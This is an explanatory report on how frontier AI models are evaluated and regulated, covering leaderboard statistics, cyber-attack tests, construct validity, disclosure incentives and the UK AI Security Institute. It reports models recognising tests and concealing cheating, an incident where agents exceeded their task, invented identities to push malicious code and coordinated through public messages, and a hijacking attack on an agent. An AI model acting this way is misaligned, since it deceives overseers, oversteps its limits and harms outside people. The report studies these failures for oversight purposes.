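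Picking the best of several variants gains more rating points when the ratings are noisier. Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names and received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way. If those are 95 per cent margins, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points by chance.

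LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two ratings' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best score is exploiting this noise. LMArena's better argument was that visitors keep voting after a model's release, and because these new votes played no part in choosing the winner, the lead it gained by luck shrinks. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as more votes arrive.

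LMArena also criticised a simulation in which ten variants produced a gain of about 100 points, because the gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen. The paper also gives a gain of about 50 points for twenty variants, so its simulated figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect. If the variants differ in quality, releasing the best one is good engineering. By September 2025, LMArena had a written policy that let every developer test several variants, with a model's score marked as preliminary until enough people had voted on it after release.

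If a law set a threshold for dangerous abilities, developers would usually want low scores. The lowest score among 27 equally capable variants would be about two standard deviations below the mean, and no new votes would come in to correct it. A regulator could require developers to report every run, or base its decision on a new test of the version the developer chose to release.

### Ten attempts

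Some of the most important tests are too expensive to repeat often. AISI built an imitation corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

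A confidence interval shows how much these counts reveal about the underlying success rate. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, and *z* = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

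The interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and from about 31 to 83 per cent for 6.

A regulator can therefore be confident that the first version could sometimes carry out the whole attack, since one success proves it. The regulator can't tell whether either version would succeed at least half the time, because both intervals include 50 per cent. The counts also don't establish that the later version was better. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, a gap of at least three would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time.

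With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 22 and 40 per cent. But AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so 100 attempts could use ten billion. The model's performance was also still improving as it approached that limit, so the success rate of 3 in 10 depends on the token budget as well as on the model.

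Counting the steps completed gives more information from the same attempts than counting only finished attacks. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI reports that the later version also completed a second network attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This is further evidence that the later version had improved.

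### Measuring the right thing

A test can have sound tasks, a fixed scoring method and thousands of attempts, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers want to measure qualities they can't observe directly, such as personality. A school mathematics benchmark may be presented as a measure of reasoning. If a model fails because it writes its answer in the wrong format, or succeeds because it remembers the question, its score is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

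Researchers can partly check whether a test measures what it is meant to by comparing its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks, for example, should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A hacking test that merely ranked models by general ability would fail the second requirement, and a threshold based on it would restrict capable models whether or not they were good at hacking.

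*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its creators drew. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, especially for ideas such as "harmlessness".

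The sources of the questions can also distort results. Over a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on material that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and the private tests that governments use, so some of the tests that matter most to regulators may be better or worse than the ones it covered. Judging a test's validity is also partly a matter of opinion. When second reviewers examined 46 of the papers, their agreement with the first was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

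The network AISI used to test Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. A legislature concerned about hospitals would need to know how well defended a typical hospital is.

### Models that recognise a test

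Evaluation awareness means that a model detects it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This most directly threatens tests of behaviour, because a model that would deceive its users might be honest whenever it suspected a test. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test.

Researchers have clear signs that models can recognise tests. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment, but it did not report how often this happened or how much it affected the results. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source AI agent in a sealed test environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research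 timeline. This shows how hard it is to disguise a test, but not that the agent changed its behaviour after working out where it was.

OpenAI's Dan Selsam, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal.

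METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were quite easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model behaved much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A rule that rewarded good test results could therefore reward models that are better at hiding misbehaviour. METR thinks that nobody can tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether a model behaves well or is avoiding detection, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

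### What an imperfect test can justify

How accurate a test must be depends on what the government will do with the result. METR rejected all three of its time horizons for Sol, but still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Ten attempts on an undefended network were enough for AISI to advise organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. That advice would be sensible even if the model's true success rate were only 11 per cent.

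Weak measurements can still agree on a trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and it used experts' guesses for many completion times. But the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's data on general software tasks gave a similar rate. AISI wouldn't predict when models would reach a particular threshold, but it was confident that they were improving quickly. These results are good evidence for investing in defence now, but a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a legal threshold.

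France's evaluation institute advises evaluators to decide first which results would change a decision, then start with light tests to find out whether deeper ones are worthwhile, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A law could work the same way. Suppose the threshold is a 30 per cent success rate on AISI's attack network. The regulator would order more tests if the upper end of a model's interval is above 30 per cent, and restrict release only if the lower end is also above 30. The first version of Mythos Preview, at 11 to 60 per cent, would face more tests, while the later version, at 31 to 83 per cent, would narrowly qualify for restriction.

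This rule makes uncertainty explicit, but it wouldn't work with too few attempts. If the later version had succeeded in 2 of 3 attempts, its observed success rate would have been higher, but its interval would have run from 21 to 94 per cent and the restriction would not have applied. The regulator would have to set the number of attempts beforehand, along with the harness, the token budget and the treatment of cheating. Statisticians can calculate how each choice affects the result, but the right choice also depends on how the government weighs a missed danger against a needless restriction.

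Whoever makes each of these choices gains some influence over the rule, and OpenAI has already argued about one of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed how much better GPT-5.6 Sol performed when it could keep its reasoning and compress long conversations. By September, ARC Prize had decided to report results from both harnesses, labelled separately. OpenAI had a reasonable case, since a test that switches off a model's normal features can understate what it can do. But OpenAI was also arguing for the set-up that gave it the higher score, and on a test of dangerous abilities it would have reason to argue for the plainer harness.

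## What do developers and academics add to the design of evaluations?

OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 served the company's interests, but it also drew on close knowledge of how the company's model works. A government that shut developers out of test design would lose that kind of knowledge, and its tests would probably miss some dangers and exaggerate others.

### What developers know

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists the information that an outside evaluator may need from a developer. Evaluators need some of it to interpret a model's results. For example, GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The drawing is less impressive if the model saw many similar ones in training, and an outsider can't check this without access to the training data.

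Other information reduces the number of test runs an evaluator needs. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Suppose it gives the right answer to a one-word question a probability of 30 per cent. An evaluator who can see that figure learns it from a single run, but one who sees only the answers would need about 80 runs to estimate it to within 10 percentage points.

The developer also has versions of the model without safeguards, which evaluators need to measure the model's full ability. Evaluators can compare these versions with the finished model to see how much protection the safeguards add.

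Few outsiders could run some of the tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a criminal could make them with further training by trying to make them as dangerous as possible itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations besides the major AI companies have the equipment and skill to do this, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. Their advice changed the final training procedure. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

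The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, acknowledges in its report on outside assessment that reviewers who only read about a method can't catch mistakes that appear when somebody runs it. But it also warns that repeating a full set of tests takes a great deal of time and computing. Assessors more often repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Developers know in advance how much time and computing a test takes, and a regulator who didn't ask them might require one too demanding for anyone to repeat. But a company that dislikes a test also has reason to exaggerate how demanding it is.

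Only developers can see how people use their products. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, developed a classifier to detect conversations about nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier already runs on real conversations with Claude models, and that early data suggests it works well. Neither organization could easily have built and tested it alone, because the agency has the secret knowledge of nuclear weapons and Anthropic has the conversations.

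### What academics know

Academics have expertise that a software company may lack or have little commercial reason to develop, such as how to check a test's construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside reviewers to check this in tests of dangerous abilities. A biology test may measure general knowledge of microbes instead of the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may mostly measure skill at puzzles.

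Answering that question takes knowledge of the subject as well as of statistics. If beginners in a virology laboratory usually fail at one delicate step, a good test should concentrate on that step, and someone who has taught beginners probably knows which one it is. OpenAI used such knowledge when it assessed GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It gave a panel of experts a version that answers even harmful requests and had them try biological scenarios of their own. The experts then judged how far the model's advice would take a motivated novice towards doing the work competently.

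Academics also have a professional reason to publish, and publishing lets other people find their mistakes. But they may have to give up some freedom to publish in order to test an unreleased model. OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors, for instance, require them to submit publications to the company for approval. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but an assessor who wants to publish an embarrassing result still needs the company's permission.

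### Faults that joint testing found

The best evidence in favour of close cooperation is that government testers have found faults that companies then fixed. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security faults in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought the product's other defences made the faults useless to an attacker, but they then found a way to combine the faults with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day of hearing about them.

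AISI spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports and attacked again after each round of repairs. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Getting past all of them with one general method now took sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing such a method would have set off many warnings.

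Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude. Anthropic patched several individual weaknesses that the government teams had found. But one attack exposed a whole class of weaknesses, and the company restructured its safeguards.

Both companies gave the testers much more access than customers get, including to unfinished safeguards and to versions of the models without safeguards. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. UK AISI says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this in-depth access is necessary for the work.

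These accounts all come from the participants, who had reason to present the partnership well. NIST also credits the testing with concrete improvements in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), but CAISI is part of NIST, and the notice relies on the companies' posts. None of the accounts gives the number of faults that remained. OpenAI also acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to discover for real attackers without the testers' access and expertise. Still, the accounts describe specific faults and repairs, and a company gains little by inventing a flaw in its own product.

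### Advice from an interested party

OpenAI and Anthropic wanted these faults found, because an attack on their customers would have hurt them too. They may be less helpful in deciding how strict a test should be. Developers already take part in such decisions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped establish and which will turn international standards into detailed specifications for assessing AI. A developer has relevant knowledge to offer such a body, but a demanding specification could delay the developer's next product.

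*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents an economic model of how much advice can convey when the adviser and the decision-maker want different decisions. The adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker doesn't. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it.

Suppose the danger of an AI model is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants the strictness of its rule to equal the danger, while the company wants it to be 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the rule's strictness and the strictness that side wanted.

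Exact numbers can't be credible here. If the regulator believed them, a company whose model had a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4 and get the rule it wanted. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, so the company would subtract another 0.1, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the company can report only whether the danger is below or above 0.7. The regulator's best response is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A company whose model is exactly at 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. The company prefers 0.35 if the danger is lower than 0.7 and 0.85 if it is higher, so it tells the truth in every case.

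The same reasoning gives the cut-off for any disagreement. If the company wants the rule to be less strict by *b*, then at the cut-off *t* its preferred strictness, *t* − *b*, must lie halfway between the two responses, *t*/2 and (1 + *t*)/2. This gives

*t* = 1/2 + 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, *t* is 0.7. When *b* reaches 0.25, *t* reaches 1, so the company would never admit to being above the cut-off and could not communicate anything credibly. The equation for the cut-offs that Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Cheap Talk* implies that a third message would be possible only if *b* were below 1/12, or about 0.083. A company with a gap of 0.1 can therefore credibly send at most two messages.

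The message "above 0.7" leaves a narrower range of possibilities than "below 0.7", so a regulator should learn more from a developer's warning about its own model than from its reassurance. On this view, Wiener had good reason to rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic had said about weapons.

Even such vague advice helps. A regulator with no information would set the strictness at 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.083. The two messages reduce that error to 0.031. But self-regulation works better in this example than a regulator who relies only on this advice. If the company chose the rule, the strictness would never be wrong by more than 0.1, and the average squared error would be at most 0.01.

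That result holds only if the gap is small, and the regulator may not know its size. If the company wanted the rule to be less strict by 0.4, letting it choose would give an average squared error of about 0.12, which is worse than setting the rule with no information about the danger. A regulator that could measure the danger directly would do better than with either method, whatever the gap.

The company would gain from that too, because the regulator's guesses also affect it. Its average loss is 0.041 when it can send only two messages and 0.01 when the regulator knows the truth. A company that doesn't yet know how dangerous its next model will be should therefore welcome a reliable outside test. It may change its mind if it learns that the model is unusually dangerous, which is a reason to agree on the test beforehand.

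Unlike the adviser in the model, real companies can lose customers or lawsuits if they lie, and their employees may contradict them. A regulator can also consult more than one adviser. Wolitzky describes a case in which two advisers know the same fact and the decision-maker responds to any disagreement by doing something they both dislike. Each then has a reason to tell the truth if the other does. Rival developers rarely know enough about each other's unreleased models to serve as the second adviser, but an academic team with real access could, as long as the company doesn't control what the team reports.

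### Why silence may not count against a company

A company's advice becomes more useful if the regulator can verify it. The company can then hide a test record but can't falsify it, and hiding it looks suspicious. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this "unraveling", because the companies with the best results disclose first and everyone else has to follow.

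If four companies' tests show dangers of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and all of them stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 0.5, for each. The companies at 0.2 and 0.4 look safer if they publish, so they do. The regulator then assumes that the remaining two average 0.7, so the company at 0.6 publishes as well. Only the company at 0.8 stays silent, and the regulator can infer its result from its silence.

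The argument assumes that every company has a result to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers may withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. In his model, outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding information or has none.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is an even chance that a company never ran the test, and that the four results are equally likely if it did. A company with a result of 0.2 or 0.4 still publishes. The companies that stay silent now include those with bad results and those with no results, and their average danger is about 0.57. A company at 0.6 or 0.8 is therefore better off staying silent. The worst company gets a rule suited to a danger of 0.57 instead of 0.8 without lying.

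AI developers can plausibly claim not to have run a test, because good tests are expensive, new models appear every few months, and outsiders cannot see what a company does on its own computers. If a large company reported no result for a cheap, routine test, people would have more reason to suspect that it was withholding the result, since few people would believe it had skipped the test.

A law that requires companies to publish all their test results can lead them to test less. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that sellers may choose not to test their products when disclosure is mandatory, whereas they do test when it is voluntary. If companies can hide bad results, outsiders suspect any company that publishes no results, so a company has to test to clear itself. If the law forbids hiding results and companies obey it, a company that publishes no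 results has not run the test. The regulator then assumes the average of 0.5 for an untested model. A test would also give 0.5 on average, so the company would pay for it and expect to gain nothing.

Enforcing disclosure rules involves a similar trade-off. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a firm that may pay a fine if an inspector catches it concealing what it knows. In the model, stricter enforcement made the firm less likely to report selectively but also less willing to look for information.

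These models strongly support a duty to test. If every developer must run a given test, none can claim to have no result, and a missing result again suggests that the developer is hiding a bad one. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, so it guards against deliberate ignorance better than California's SB 53, which mainly requires publication. But the duty has to specify how hard the developer must try, or a company could meet it with a test too weak to find anything.

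A regulator also has to limit how many times a company can try to pass a test, because every test sometimes passes a model that should have failed. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a paper on how companies respond to regulators' tests, warns that a company that knows the error rate may find it worthwhile to submit many borderline or bad models. The paper traces the problem to statistical tests that take no account of what the company stands to gain. Suppose a test passes 5 per cent of dangerous models, an approved model earns $200 million, and each submission costs $4 million. A dangerous model then earns $10 million on average, which is more than it costs to submit. Submitting it would lose money only if the error rate fell below 2 per cent or failing became more expensive.

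### Academics who depend on companies

An academic is a useful second adviser only if the developer has no influence over what the academic says. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla questioned academics' independence in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Of the computer scientists at four leading North American universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies.

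The study describes academic AI before ChatGPT, and researchers have since become more dependent on industry in other ways. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. A professor who wants to study a frontier model therefore usually needs a company's permission, and often its computing credits. The disclosures in the 2025 *Science* article on evidence-based AI policy show that some professors also work part-time for companies or have founded their own.

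None of this proves that funded researchers reach biased conclusions. The Abdallas counted financial ties, and showing bias would require comparing the findings of funded and unfunded researchers on the same questions. Companies also tend to fund and hire people who are already good at the work. A regulator that excluded everyone with a company tie would lose many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and the remaining experts might never have seen one without its safeguards.

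Disclosure of funding is a more practical safeguard. Readers who know who paid for a study can check its methods more carefully, but they can't see the studies that nobody proposed because no company would have provided the model. Public grants and public computing would help with that problem, although researchers would still need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

### The FrontierMath contract

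The dispute over FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark whose faulty problems Epoch AI later corrected, shows how a funding arrangement can damage trust in a test. Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024 with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians, and the first version of the paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch updated the paper around the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

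In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that most of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them, along with their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

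OpenAI funded a benchmark that became widely used and was expensive to make, because it needed hundreds of research-level problems. No public evidence shows that the company broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it, for example by noticing which kinds of problem its model fails and adjusting its methods. Because the disclosure came late, mathematicians helped to build the test without knowing about OpenAI's involvement, and the paper's first readers couldn't take it into account.

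Epoch's main safeguard was to keep the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. Suppose a model solves 25 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If its ability is genuine and the two sets are equally hard, it should solve about 12 of the 50. The chance of it solving 5 or fewer through bad luck is less than 1 per cent, so a score that low would be good reason to suspect that access to the other solutions had helped.

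Epoch also ran its own test of o3 when OpenAI released the model in April 2025, and got a score of about 10 per cent. It suggested several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. The released model was also not the version OpenAI had tested in December. Bucknall and colleagues had warned that versions might differ in this way, because a developer may have a commercial reason to test one version and sell another. They suggest giving each version a unique identifier, so that outsiders can check they are testing the right one without the developer having to reveal how it works.

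Keeping questions secret is harder because an evaluator who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the questions to the company's computers. The company could record them there, so a hidden test may stay secret only until it is first used. Bucknall and colleagues therefore explore cryptographic methods and special hardware that could protect both the evaluator's questions and the developer's model.

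## How do the UK's AI Security Institute and its foreign counterparts work?

AISI faced the same problem of keeping its test questions secret from the start, because it had to test models on the developers' computers. It resolved this by negotiating with the companies. It also negotiates for access to unreleased models, since no British law entitles it to see them.

### From task force to institute

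In May 2023, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let British officials test its models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the testers were to come from the month-old Frontier AI Taskforce, which was modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. According to the AI Security Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher when the investor Ian Hogarth arrived as the Taskforce's chair that June. A year later there were more than 30. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

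In January 2025 TIME put the UK institute's public funding at £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. The UK institute had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), which Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri wrote in a personal capacity, counts this recruitment as a success because the institute pays less than private companies do. The article also credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release.

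The institute developed inside a government department, so it answers to ministers. TIME points out that ministers have a reason not to antagonise AI companies, since the government is counting on the industry for growth and the companies can expand in the UK or withdraw.

### One test, from request to publication

Sunak announced that the companies had promised "early or priority access", and his officials then had to work out what that meant. According to TIME, they first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let the government study a model far more deeply than by asking it questions. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then want it too. Officials decided they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that asking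 had been a mistake.

The government still worried that a company could record the test questions and adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour from testers. The two sides agreed that the companies would not log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and that the testers would not type classified information into the models. AISI has to trust the companies to keep to the agreement.

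Testers can't ask about real secrets, so they use substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. This inference is reasonable for general laboratory skill, but less reliable if the developer has removed material about dangerous viruses from the training data, because the model may then do well on questions about the harmless virus and badly on questions about the dangerous one.

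*Our First Year*, a 2024 account by Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, describes how the institute tests models. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to assess it quickly, and specialists then work through realistic threats with it in more depth. AISI also runs studies resembling randomised trials, in which novices or computing students attempt a task with AI and researchers measure whether it helped them. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, though TIME could identify only three that it had tested before their public launch.

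The testers tell the developer about any faults they find, as they did when they attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank CEPA, reports that OpenAI fixed every fault they found in GPT-5 before releasing it. Ilott and Leung don't explain whether a developer may also read a draft of AISI's public findings or ask for changes. This matters for AISI's independence because an evaluator can soften a report without changing the scores.

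The public learns much less than the developer. In a paper on its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute said it would publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary and sensitive material, and would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It has good reason to withhold such information, since a published list of ways past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But TIME found that the institute often disclosed neither its results nor whether the company had acted on them, so outsiders couldn't judge how much difference the testing made.

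AISI can't stop a company from releasing a model, whatever it finds, and it never certifies a model as safe. Irving told TIME that evaluations are not yet good enough to rule out every risk, and that only the companies could run some of the experiments that would help.

### Will AISI criticise the companies it depends on?

Irving told TIME that AISI wants to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that it has little choice while their cooperation is voluntary.

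It has still published unwelcome findings. Joint tests with its American counterpart in 2024 found that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards of a version of Claude, Anthropic's model. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, was much more serious and named two companies' models. It describes a comparison of two imitation computer networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts to solve a security challenge. AISI had given the AI agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

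AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are not reliable estimates of each model's rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

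The report attributes the incident to AISI's mistakes as well as the models' behaviour. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, so the security team didn't notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July, until general monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and hadn't reconsidered it quickly enough. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

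AISI printed its suppliers' names beside the word "deceptive", which suggests that it won't protect them at any cost but is only weak evidence of its independence. The agents had acted against outsiders, including users of the software platform GitHub, whom AISI had to notify, so the incident would have been hard to keep quiet. The report also stresses that the models were not on sale in the form tested, and it doesn't accuse either company of a bad decision. A stronger test would be whether AISI would publish, against a developer's wishes, a finding that a model was about to go on sale without adequate safeguards.

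### Goodwill and products

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published the fullest early criticism in *Safety first?* (2024). The paper cites press reports that three of the four leading developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it requested to their latest models. It also warns that the public might get a different version of a model from the one AISI tested. It argues that the evaluations of the time suited companies better than the public, since companies prioritise problems that could embarrass them.

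The Ada Lovelace Institute's deeper objection was that AISI tested models instead of the products built on them. A general-purpose model may be used in a tutoring app or a benefits office, and evaluators can learn little about either use by testing the model alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to test products where they are used, alongside each sector's regulators. It also wanted the law to give AISI access to models and training data and the power to block releases.

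AISI now largely accepts the point about products. In February 2026 it reported a consensus among the world's institutes that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but added that nobody had settled how. Singapore's institute has since written guidance recommending realistic test environments and measures that cover how a system reached its result. The objection is also weaker for some dangers than for others. Whether a chatbot treats benefit claimants fairly depends on the office that uses it, but a model that can plan a network attack is a concern wherever criminals can get access to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's opinion of AISI seems to have improved, since CEPA quotes a later assessment in which the institute called AISI's work "world-leading".

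The complaint that AISI relies on companies' goodwill has grown stronger. In September 2026, according to Politico's reporting as summarised by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. This could happen without any developer falling out with AISI, so the institute's care over its relationships did not protect its access.

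A British law might not have prevented it either. If one government ordered a company to share a model and another asked it to wait, the company would probably listen first to the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that Britain could make access to models a condition of selling to its market of nearly 70 million people. A company that refused would then risk losing that market, but the government would have to be willing to go without the product.

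Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue instead that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to set requirements for British firms that check AI systems, and to build on Inspect, its free testing software, which institutes and evaluators in several countries already use. This would make AISI harder to bypass, but would leave it less time to test unreleased models. It is one of very few bodies that test those models and have no product to sell.

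### The missing law

Labour won the 2024 election promising "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they called critical to the institute's power and independence. Two years later the government had not done so. A witness complained to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the promised bill was late and that ministers had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

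On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from all parties and both Houses, called for a broad AI Bill and a single AI regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee argues that existing law applies mainly to organisations that use AI and much less to those that design it. British regulators can't test a system before release or keep a dangerous one off the market. However, the data protection regulator told the committee that it did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

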